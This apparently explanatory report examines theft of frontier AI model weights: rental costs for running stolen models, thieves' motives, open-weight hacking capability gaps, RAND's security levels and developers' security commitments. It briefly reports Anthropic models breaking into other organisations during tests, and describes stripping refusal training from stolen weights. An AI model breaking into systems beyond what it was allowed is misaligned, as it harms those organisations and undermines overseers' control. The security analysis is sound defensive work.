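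These minimums leave out working memory. As a model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them, and each conversation takes up its own memory. Eight H100s hold 640 GB, which leaves 30 GB once the 4-bit file is loaded. Eight of the later H200s, with 141 GB each, leave more than 500 GB.

Most private people would rent computing power. The August prices below are medians from Akash Network, which runs a marketplace for it. The October prices are from the cloud company Nebius, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

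| Chip | Memory | Fewest chips for the 610 GB file | Median rent per chip-hour, August 2026 | Nebius' price per chip-hour, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 8 | $3.38 | $4.50 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 5 | $4.47 | $5.40 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 3 | $7.98 | $9.50 |

Nebius charges $43.20 an hour for a machine with eight H200s, or about $2,100 for a weekend and $31,500 for a month. A keen hobbyist could afford a weekend, but most could not afford a month. Availability may be a bigger obstacle than price. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, cites an industry tracker that described getting eight chips of this generation at short notice as "no longer routine".

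Purchase prices are harder to establish. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a Chinese market report from September, gives one quote of 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 machine, or nearly $500,000 at 7 yuan to the dollar. The same machine rented for up to 85,000 yuan a month. At that top rate, a buyer would need 40 months to recover the price, before paying for electricity. SMM warns that a single quote is weak evidence of market prices, and American export controls push up prices in China. Akash cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $3.99 million for a rack of NVIDIA's newer GB300 system, which holds 72 chips, or around $55,000 per chip.

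### How many agents could run at once?

An AI agent is a model that a program calls repeatedly to carry out a task in many steps. Twenty agents can share one copy of the weights, because the chips can process their requests together. Each agent works more slowly as more of them share the chips.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, measures how fast machines can run Kimi K2.5 and its successors, which are Chinese open-weight models with a trillion parameters. Its test requests contain about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The figures suggest that eight H200s can serve about 20 users at once at about 40 tokens (30 words) a second each, or about 800 tokens a second in total. With only 11 users, each gets nearly 60 tokens a second. Four B300s can serve about 24 users at 40 tokens a second each.

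A machine could probably run fewer agents with Mistral Large 4, which uses 52 billion parameters for each token, than with the Kimi models, which use 32 billion. Agents also need more memory when they work through very long documents. But an agent often waits for a program or website to respond, and other agents can use the chips in the meantime. Twenty agents per machine is a reasonable working estimate.

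With $100,000 to spend over one month, a person could rent three H200 machines and run about 60 agents day and night. The number of models in the collection doesn't enter into the calculation:

| Models on disk | H200 chips | Agents at once | Rent for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | about 20 | $31,500 |
| 32 | 8 | about 20 | $31,500 |
| 1 | 24 | about 60 | $94,600 |
| 32 | 24 | about 60 | $94,600 |

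A second model of the same size would not fit in memory alongside the first. The holder could swap one for the other, but reading 610 GB from an ordinary hard disk at 250 MB a second takes about 40 minutes, and no agent can work during that time. Smaller models could run together, but they would have to split the machine's processing power.

A varied collection lets its owner choose a model to suit the task. One model may be better at code and another at Chinese, and a small one can handle easy jobs with less compute. But someone who already has a capable general model gains much more from another machine than from another model. Even 24 chips are far below the reporting thresholds that governments have considered for large stocks of compute.

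### Which motives pay?

Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists reasons to steal a leading model. He calls the post hastily written and is thinking more of states than of private thieves, but much of his reasoning about money applies to both.

Saving money is a poor reason to steal a model for **one's own use**. On SemiAnalysis' test requests, 20 agents on an H200 machine would read about 23 million tokens an hour and write about 2.9 million. At Mistral's prices for Mistral Large 4, which include $0.70 per million input tokens, the same work would cost about $22, or half the machine's hourly rent. The real difference would be larger, because agents resend much of the same text at every step and Mistral charges only a tenth as much for input it has recently processed. Leading closed models cost several times more per token, so a thief who kept a machine busy around the clock might save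 money. Someone who asks a few dozen questions a day would be far better off with a subscription.

Running the model privately also keeps the user's questions secret and makes access permanent. A criminal, or a company with secrets to protect, may value that enough to pay the difference, but an open-weight model offers the same privacy without theft.

**Selling answers from a stolen model** is unlikely to be profitable. SemiAnalysis estimates that a very large cloud company that owns its H200s can run the Kimi models for $0.39 per million tokens of combined input and output. Someone who rents the chips at Nebius' price would pay about $1.73. Banerjee argues that even a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices. He makes an exception for a stolen model that customers can't yet buy, but expects the developer to respond by releasing its best model and undercutting the thief, unless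 corporate bureaucracy slows it down. People who resell hijacked access can charge low prices only because their victims pay for the chips.

A thief could instead **sell the file**. Banerjee thinks a government might pay $100 million or more for a leading model, then gives reasons to doubt it, chiefly that open-weight models are only a few months behind. A private seller would have further difficulties. Buyers would want to test the file before paying, and the first buyer could resell it. The seller would also have to approach governments or rich companies without attracting the attention of the police. A thief who already knows a buyer, such as an employee with a contact at a rival firm, probably has the best chance of making a sale.

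**Ransom** requires neither chips nor an outside buyer, because the victim pays. It suits criminal gangs better than any other way of making money from weights, and they already have experience threatening to publish stolen data. The victim can't verify that the gang deleted every copy, so a payment may buy only a delay. A developer whose model will be outdated in six months might still find a delay worth paying for. A hospital or bank whose customised model contains traces of private records would have a longer-lasting reason to pay. No leading developer is publicly known to have paid a ransom for weights.

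People who want notoriety, or who believe that all weights should be public, can get what they want by posting a link. Posting costs almost nothing and earns nothing, and it leaves the file with no resale value for anyone else. Banerjee considers activists more likely than states to do this, because a state that published an American company's model would face diplomatic consequences. Publishing also makes the theft easy to prove. He describes how a developer could train a model to give a distinctive response to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on any suspicious model that appears online.

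Some thieves may want a model that **refuses nothing**. Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further, which can remove its safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, describes refusal training as often easy for such a person to reverse. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security firm Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model already has a version without these safeguards. So for this purpose too, a theft is worth the trouble only if the stolen model can do something dangerous that open-weight models can't.

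The most valuable target in Banerjee's account is an **unreleased model that speeds up AI research**. His example is a future model that makes a developer's researchers five times as productive. A thief could get the same benefit only with a research team and a large number of chips, so this motive fits a competing company or a state, and hardly any private person. Weights reveal a model's architecture and little else, so a thief would mostly not learn how the developer trained it. Banerjee makes an exception for a model trained on the company's internal documents, because the thief could ask it about them.

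### Does a stolen model matter when free ones are nearly as good?

Many people doubt that theft by individuals matters much, because anyone who waits a few months can download a comparable model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one capability score. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in score was 8 points, about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

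The gap in hacking ability is more concerning. AISI gave models 70 short security tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that require an expert. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated networks, including one whose 32 steps would take a human expert around 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

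AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from a small set of networks. Those networks also lacked the active defenders that a well-protected real network would have. AISI doubts that it got the best possible performance from the open models, so the true gap could be slightly smaller. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for hacking at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest American closed models. By October, the newer GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

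These figures are measured from a model's release, so they understate the lead a thief could gain by stealing an internal model. If someone stole a model three months before its release, and open models caught up four months after the release, the thief would have a seven-month lead over anyone relying on free downloads.

An average lag also obscures sudden jumps in ability. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest increases in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing, and AISI said its estimate could not predict whether open models would match them on the same schedule. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair systems before everyone has similar tools. Someone who stole the weights of Mythos Preview in April would have had the model while the companies in Project Glasswing were still looking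 for flaws in their own software.

Counting agents also overstates how much compute limits a private person, because a single success can do a lot of damage. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, which would rent the eight-chip machine for 23 hours. Finding a single serious flaw may therefore take one machine for a day, far less than the hundreds of chips needed to run a company staffed by AI agents. The finding partly supports both sides, since the model was free and nobody had to steal anything.

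The developer can't withdraw a stolen copy, but whether this matters after the first few months depends on how the copy's value changes. If computing gets cheaper, a holder may later be able to use a stock that is too large for them to run today. But GPU rents rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that before late 2025, most observers expected rents for H100s and H200s to drop sharply as newer chips arrived. Instead, customers booked all the capacity due to open before August or September 2026.

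Two reports on the same data from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz give different figures for the rise in chip rents since January. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* puts it at 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100, while the Russian-language *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) puts it at 143% and 54%. Newer chips offset part of the rise. Based on Nebius' prices and SemiAnalysis' measurements, a B300 does the same work as an H200 for about 30% less. But the H200's rent more than doubled, so running an old model on rented chips almost certainly still cost more in October than in January.

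Rents may well fall over the next several years, but most old models will be of little use by then. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the leading models within a year or less. So a person who keeps a stolen trillion-parameter model until the hardware is affordable will probably find that a much smaller free model performs better. The exceptions are models that contain something later ones won't, such as a version that a company trained on its private records. A stored copy of that version could remain harmful for as long as the records are sensitive.

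The sceptics are therefore right about most thefts that a private person might commit. A hobbyist who steals a slightly outdated chatbot gains very little. The sceptics' case is weaker for an unreleased model that is far ahead at one dangerous skill, where a few months matter and a weekend of rented computing may be enough. Banerjee thinks thieves of modest ability are very unlikely to get such a model and worries more about states. That is a reason to rank private thieves lower, but the loss would be no smaller if one stole the model or bought it from someone who had.

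### Why people collect open-weight models

Lawful collectors download models from Hugging Face or through torrents, which let people who have parts of a file pass them on to others without a central server. Mistral released its first model as a torrent in September 2023. Nobody appears to have counted private collections or measured their size.

The most practical reason to keep copies is that models disappear from the sites that host them. In April 2024, a team at Microsoft published the model WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day because the team had skipped a required test for toxic answers. People who had downloaded the model put it back online, as its licence allowed. That August, the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image model, from Hugging Face, and other users soon supplied replacements.

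Companies also stop supporting models long before everyone has finished with them. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) lists that model as deprecated from 31 October 2026, less than eleven months after its release, and directs customers to Mistral Large 4. When a company retires a closed model, nobody can use it any more, but anyone with the weights of Mistral Large 3 can keep using it. This matters to a researcher who needs to repeat an experiment exactly or a business that has built a product around one version's behavior.

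Niels Provos, a security researcher, made a similar case in a June essay. According to Noqta's summary, he argued that people who run a model themselves can keep an exact version and record all of its reasoning for later inspection, and that no political order can take the model away. He cited the overnight loss of access to Claude Fable 5 as a warning. Collectors had another reason to worry in July, when Anthropic referred to reports that some American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

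A collector without a data centre can still use part of the collection. NVIDIA's V100, a chip almost ten years old, can run some medium-sized language models, and *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* reports that versions with 32 GB of memory have begun to sell at a premium of about $200. The largest models can't be run at home and are mostly useful as backups, which the owner could run on a rented machine if they became unavailable elsewhere.

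### The July 2026 letter and the reply to it

The industry makes its main argument for letting many people hold powerful models in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both mostly sell closed models, and that Anthropic did not. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counts 235 signatories.

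Much of the letter is about economics. A business or university can build on an open model without paying to train its own or to use the most expensive closed model, and can keep its data on its own machines. The signatories also expect competition among many suppliers to lower prices.

The letter's argument about safety is more relevant to theft. It concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that people can alter them in ways that are hard to trace or undo. But it argues that relying only on closed models is also risky, because intruders can breach them and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't see. If a few companies hold all the advanced models, each company becomes a single point of failure. When models are widely held, many teams can look for weaknesses, and defenders have tools as good as the attackers'.

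The point about concentration is strong, given how few people can currently check what happens inside a leading developer. It is less clear that open weights would help, since a company can publish one model and keep a better one for itself. The signatories include chipmakers, cloud companies and hosts such as Hugging Face and Fireworks AI, which earn money when customers run open models. The signatories write about organisations throughout and don't discuss what a private individual might do with a stock of models.

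Amodei replied for Anthropic three days later. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing to stop misuse, because the people likely to misuse them are rarely legitimate American businesses. He proposed mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, along with tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation.

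His main objection was to the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while even a successful vaccine programme takes years. Defenders are better placed in software, because a maker can fix a flaw and send the update to millions of machines within days, but many organisations install updates late.

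Critics of the reply pointed out that Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if customers trusted open ones less. Anthropic's proposal is still compatible with much of the letter. Both acknowledge that nobody can recall released weights, and the letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", which doesn't rule out all restrictions. The two differ on whether a developer should have to show that a model is safe before releasing it irreversibly.

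People outside both camps have also joined the argument. The Italian programmer who writes as antirez calls open weights the mildest of AI's risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading company, while it tests a new model or when someone with access makes a mistake. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI considers that overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

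## Which security controls protect weights, and how strong are they?

A developer that keeps its weights closed relies on ordinary computer security, plus a few controls that exploit the files' large size. RAND's 2024 study, led by Sella Nevo, is the usual reference for both. It sorts the controls into five levels by the attackers they should stop.

### RAND's five security levels

The study starts from 38 attack vectors (ways to get closer to the weights), grouped into nine categories. Four cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, defeating the login system, and bypassing the main defences through a forgotten copy or an incorrect setting. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems (including distillation), access to networks that should be closed, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and bribing, blackmailing or planting staff. Attackers have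 already used the vast majority of these methods, though not necessarily against an AI company.

Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, since a good firewall does not stop a bribed engineer. Each level therefore includes many kinds of measures, as well as everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their budget for one operation | Examples of what it adds |
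|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Encrypted weights, access logs, two-step login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, hardware login keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million | Narrow interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
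| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for theft by private individuals. SL2 mainly means applying standard security measures everywhere. For example, staff must install security updates on their own devices within seven days, and the company must either prevent stray copies of the weights or search for them regularly. But SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

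SL3 is designed for an attacker who already has some access, as an employee or as an outsider using an employee's account. It requires two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 eight. SL3 also includes frequent sweeps of the premises for unauthorised devices, which might find a hidden recorder like the one at OpenAI.

### How RAND made its estimates

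RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and the rest included government security specialists, independent experts and two specialists in insider threats. RAND's acknowledgments include Jason Clinton and Vijay Bolina, who ran security at Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the time. The companies therefore helped shape the scale that others now use to judge them. Their input probably made the scale more realistic, but they also had an interest in keeping its requirements affordable.

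The experts scored each attack vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, by how likely a single operation was to succeed. They were to imagine an average technology company with only SL1 security, plus any defence the attack was meant to overcome. Success meant getting usefully closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. RAND then generally put each countermeasure in the lowest level at which the attackers scored above 1.

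Eight of the vectors scored 1 for every class of attacker up to criminal syndicates and insiders, but higher for states. That leaves as many as 30 vectors that at least some private attackers could use. Each score is for one attempt by the most capable member of a class, so it overstates the danger from a typical criminal. But a company that many people attack faces a higher total risk than any one score reflects.

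RAND describes these scores as a rough centre of opinion, not a mathematical average, because most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors and some gave ranges or remarks. RAND did not test them by building an SL3 system and hiring people to attack it. It also says the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme.

The experts agreed more about weaker attackers than about states, and they largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain. Their opinions varied widely on physical entry, suppliers and the recruitment of staff, which are central to insider theft. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

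The estimates were also made before AI agents became good at hacking. Hacktron's intrusion at OpenAI cost less than $3,000 in AI use. If $10,000 now buys work that used to need a team, a lone professional can do some of what RAND expected only from a syndicate. A company that met the 2024 SL2 requirements would then be protected against fewer attackers than RAND intended.

### Work on the highest level

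RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. An earlier outside assessment, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most AI labs at SL2 or SL3 and estimated that SL5 could take five years of research and development.

The SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists that works with AI companies, is trying to shorten that delay and published its first draft recommendations in late 2025. It wants developers to be able to adopt SL5 before they need it, because data centres take years to build and a company can't easily add a separate network or thicker shielding afterwards.

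RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for data centers that would run trained models at SL5. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. Users' questions and the model's answers need to travel in opposite directions, so they take separate paths, which the operator can inspect and limit individually. The design also calls for mathematical proof that the rules for passing data between the parts work as intended.

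SL5 is meant to stop state attackers, but its rules on removing data would also stop most insiders. RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL5 would prevent even people with approved access from taking large amounts of data out of the room. It makes an exception for weights in production use, because customers have to reach them over the internet. The later design for inference centres is meant to close that gap.

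### Fewer copies and narrower access

Every copy of the weights needs the same protection as the original. RAND lists five places where a copy may be in use: training, research, the company's internal services, its public service, and the premises of customers who run the model themselves. At SL3, the company manages storage centrally and keeps weights on dedicated machines. LLaMA and miqu leaked through copies that Meta and Mistral had given to outsiders, so controlling copies is one of the few measures that would clearly have made a difference in a known leak.

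A popular service can't run on a single copy of the weights, because it might use a thousand machines that each need the weights in memory. The realistic aim is to reduce the number of copies that a person can open as a file.

Most employees need to use a model or train it further, but few need to read its weights. A company can therefore limit most staff to narrow interfaces, such as a program that answers questions or one that accepts training data and starts an approved job, with no command for downloading the weights. RAND recommends keeping these programs simple, with as little outside code as possible, to leave fewer places for a flaw. Banks already use a similar idea in hardware security modules, which approve transactions with a secret key that never leaves the device. RAND recommends developing an equivalent for AI models.

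Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company cut access to the low tens of people. Others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Narrow interfaces resolve part of this dispute because they would let hundreds of researchers work with a model while only a few administrators could read its weights. Those administrators would then become more attractive targets for bribery or credential theft.

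### Controls on the people with access

**Two-person authorisation** can protect stored weights as well as running systems. It would apply to reading the weight file directly and to changing the program that controls access to it. This would stop an employee acting alone or an outsider with one stolen account. Reviewers trusting each other too readily is less of a problem here, because direct access should be rare and an odd request is easier to notice among few.

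**Insider-threat programmes** look for warning signs by comparing records that different departments normally keep separate. A colleague allegedly scanned Linwei Ding's badge for him while he was away. The badge records alone would have suggested he was at work, but comparing them with his travel or login records could have revealed his absence. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes an insider-threat programme, a way for staff to report concerns, and a notice to employees that the company monitors access to weights. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity.

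How well these programmes work at AI companies is hard to judge, since companies rarely disclose that they have dissuaded someone from stealing. The programmes also reduce trust, because the people who look for thieves could use the same records to find employees who speak to outside evaluators. This is a particular concern after OpenAI's disputed dismissals in October.

### Keeping weights encrypted in use

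Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but the computer must decrypt them to use them. An administrator of the machine may then be able to read them from memory. **Confidential computing** prevents this by decrypting data only inside a protected area of the hardware that even the machine's operator can't inspect.

The developer stores the weights in encrypted form on the host's machine and keeps the key elsewhere. When the machine starts, its chips produce a signed report of the software they are running. The developer's key server compares this report with the approved version and releases the key only if they match. The machine therefore will not get the key if somebody has altered the software to save a copy of the weights.

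RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for everyday use. The H100 was NVIDIA's first data-centre chip to support it. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues at Phala Network, which sells confidential computing services, reported in 2024 that the technique slowed typical language-model requests on an H100 by less than 7%, and large models hardly at all. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published design principles for running models with confidential computing.

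This control is especially useful against an intruder or dishonest employee at a hosting company. It offers little protection against a developer's own engineer who has permission to approve the software. It also moves some of the trust from the host to the chip's manufacturer.

### Limiting outgoing data

If a network caps the speed of outgoing data, larger models take longer to steal. At one megabyte a second, the 1.05 TB version of Mistral Large 4 would take about 12 days to copy out. The table compares this with the published 4-bit file and a small adapter.

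| Limit on outgoing data | 1.05 TB model | 610 GB model | 35 MB adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 MB a second (1 Gbit/s) | 2.3 hours | 1.4 hours | Under a second |
| 10 MB a second | 29 hours | 17 hours | 3.5 seconds |
| 1 MB a second | 12 days | 7 days | 35 seconds |
| 0.1 MB a second | 122 days | 71 days | 6 minutes |

The extra time helps only if monitoring has a fair chance of noticing the transfer. A security team with a 30% chance of detecting a transfer on any given day would catch about 99% of transfers that last 12 days, but only 3% of those that finish in 2.3 hours. These figures assume that each day's chance is independent of the others, but a monitor that misses a transfer one day may miss it the next day for the same reason. Google took about 19 months to discover Ding's copying, so a delay of 12 days would not have been enough by itself. Someone with the authority to cut the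 connection also has to be on duty, including at weekends.

RAND's experts had a heated debate about these bandwidth limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. They may have disagreed partly because they had different kinds of work in mind. A machine that writes 800 tokens a second sends out only about 3 kilobytes of text each second, so a limit of 1 MB a second is enough for about 300 such machines. Video needs far more bandwidth. A research team that moves checkpoints between data centres could not work under that limit and would need a faster, closely supervised route.

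Limits on outgoing data offer almost no protection for small files. Ding's 2,000 pages, at roughly 500 megabytes, would pass in about eight minutes under a limit of 1 MB a second. Adapters are also small, so customers who stored them with Fireworks AI had to rely on other controls.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 security controls, including two-party approval for access to weights, restrictions on what software staff computers may run, and early limits on outgoing data. Anthropic said the protections were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, such as criminal groups and corporate spies.

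About a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the range of insiders it meant to stop. The revised policy excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process weights. ASL-3 should therefore stop an accountant, or someone using the accountant's stolen login, but Anthropic did not promise to stop an engineer who works on those systems. RAND's SL3 covers both kinds of insider. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, criticised the change at the time for weakening a requirement just before it took effect.

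Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also sets goals in a published roadmap, including "moonshot" research into much stronger information security, which Anthropic treats as public targets rather than firm commitments. The policy drops the earlier promise to pause development whenever safeguards fell short, so weak security is less likely to stop a training run under the written policy than it was before.

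At the end of August, Anthropic announced further changes after its models broke into other organisations during tests. It halted external hacking evaluations and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a new system that automatically monitors for misuse without keeping any of a business customer's data. These measures concern what models and customers do and would not prevent someone from copying the weights.

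**Google DeepMind** uses RAND's security levels directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends roughly SL2 for a model that could give major help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for a model that greatly speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that could fully automate that research. SL2 is a low standard for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because it doesn't cover theft by organised crime or insiders. Google presents the levels as recommendations for the whole industry and says their value depends on how widely other companies adopt them.

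**OpenAI** names the types of control it uses but does not specify a RAND level. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework calls for several layers of defence, restricted access, supply-chain security and regular third-party audits. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved some sensitive technology to machines without internet access, blocked outside connections unless staff approved them, and introduced fingerprint checks for some rooms.

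| Company | Whom it says its protections address | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders | Insiders who work on systems that process weights; the most capable states |
| Google DeepMind | Depends on the model's abilities, from opportunistic professionals (SL2) to leading state groups (SL4) | Insiders and organised crime at SL2 |
| OpenAI | Insiders, criminals and states | How capable an attacker it expects to stop |

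Outsiders have checked relatively little of this. Anthropic and OpenAI hold common security certificates such as SOC 2, for which an auditor checks that a company follows its stated procedures. RAND expects much more at SL3, including testing by a well-funded, elite outside team with access to the design and code, and tests that include insider theft. None of the three companies appears to have published the results of such a test on its weight storage. Small teams from Cathedral and Hacktron reached other systems, and the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI mainly study how models behave.

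The Washington Times (June 2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American agencies, had met insiders from the leading labs and found some of their defences against espionage pitiful. More recently, researchers found a flaw affecting all three companies that could expose their models' full reasoning, which the companies had tried to encrypt, according to Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race*. The flaw did not involve weights, but three well-funded security teams had left the same kind of information exposed, which is a reason to have the controls that protect weights tested independently.

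### Time, money and suppliers

Security measures that slow people down were the most controversial in RAND's interviews. A researcher who has to use an approved interface may have to wait for another team to add a feature before trying an idea that they could have tried the same afternoon if they could copy the checkpoint freely. RAND expects SL4 to require sacrificing much more speed and convenience than the levels below it.

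Competition makes those sacrifices harder to accept. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Five people familiar with the company's practices said staff had complained about security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They said, for example, that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects. After talks with the leadership and the board, some believed that management cared more about keeping up with rivals than about security.

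In August, OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one of The Indian Express' sources. If that figure is right, OpenAI has taken many engineers off the products that customers pay for.

Security specialists cost far less than separate buildings, special hardware and delayed research. Most counter-intelligence posts at AI companies pay $200,000 to $500,000 a year, and top corporate security chiefs can earn $1 million to $4 million, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. Fifty specialists would cost $10 million to $25 million a year, well under the $78 million reported for training GPT-4. But Christopher Falkenberg, a former US Secret Service agent who runs a risk-management firm, told the newspaper that demand for experienced people exceeds supply. A company has to pay for its security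 itself, even though much of the harm from a theft could fall on other people.

Weak security at suppliers limits what any of this spending can achieve. At SL3, RAND wants suppliers to be as secure as the developer, but a developer can't inspect everything it buys. In Nevo and Rodriguez's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo calls the software and hardware used for machine learning "shockingly insecure" compared with other infrastructure. He says companies usually don't audit the built-in software of AI chips, and some widely used tools come with a warning that they weren't designed for secure settings. He blames the rush to bring products to market.

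Nevo cites the SolarWinds attack to show the damage a supplier's failure can do. A group linked to Russian intelligence put a backdoor into updates of widely used network software. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the attackers chose more than 200 of them for further intrusion. Private criminals have since exploited suppliers in similar ways. For example, hackers tampered with LiteLLM in the attack that reached Mercor.

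Hosts are an even more direct risk because they may hold the weights, as Fireworks AI's customers found out in October. Leading developers also depend on outside data centres. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on machines owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own ASL-3 commitment. He reasoned that the policy promised protection from corporate espionage, yet senior staff at those cloud companies could probably obtain the weights if they chose to. He was inferring this from outside and did not claim that anyone had tried. Confidential computing is the technical control that most directly addresses his concern, but it has to cover every machine where the model runs.

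### Christiano's judgement and OpenAI's reply

Hayes reports that Paul Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, "We are not able to adequately secure AI developments." Christiano sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and advises CAISI, the US government's testing centre, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He was also among the experts RAND thanked in 2024. Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) makes clear that he spoke only for himself in the lectures, not for OpenAI.

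How strong the controls need to be depends on the attacker. Christiano described a scenario in which further progress looked dangerous and Americans wanted to slow down. If a rival such as China had already taken the models or the methods behind them, the United States would have to choose between continuing with technology it considered unsafe and falling behind. Avoiding that choice means stopping a determined state, which RAND considered impossible in 2024. "If China wants to get the stuff, China will get the stuff," Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Vox, according to Nelson's *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Shows How Easily America's AI Secrets Could Slip Out*.

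Neither remark shows that a criminal gang or a single employee could take a leading model's weights, and Christiano was talking about algorithms, which are much harder to protect than weights. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop later if they must. A slower pace would also matter for private theft, because it would remove the main reason companies give for postponing controls.

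OpenAI's public answer responded to its employees' complaints, not to Christiano. Elana Widmann, a spokesperson, told The Indian Express that OpenAI is among the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and states. She said its recent actions showed the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room after about two days, which supports her claim about detection. But finding a recorder in a meeting room is weak evidence of how well OpenAI guards its weights, and Widmann gave no security level or outside test result that would place its defences on RAND's scale.

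## Is it illegal to take, keep or share leaked weights?

Breaking into a developer's systems to copy weights is a crime in the United States, the EU and the UK. Knowingly receiving the copy is often unlawful too, though in many cases the owner can only sue. The law is least clear about someone who downloads the file from a public link months later, because claims against them depend on the weights still being secret or on someone owning a copyright in them. The table outlines US federal law and contracts.

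| Person | Computer-misuse law | Trade-secret law | Copyright | Licence or contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | Applies | Applies | Uncertain | Rarely relevant |
| Insider with lawful access | Applies only to areas closed to them | Applies | Uncertain | Applies |
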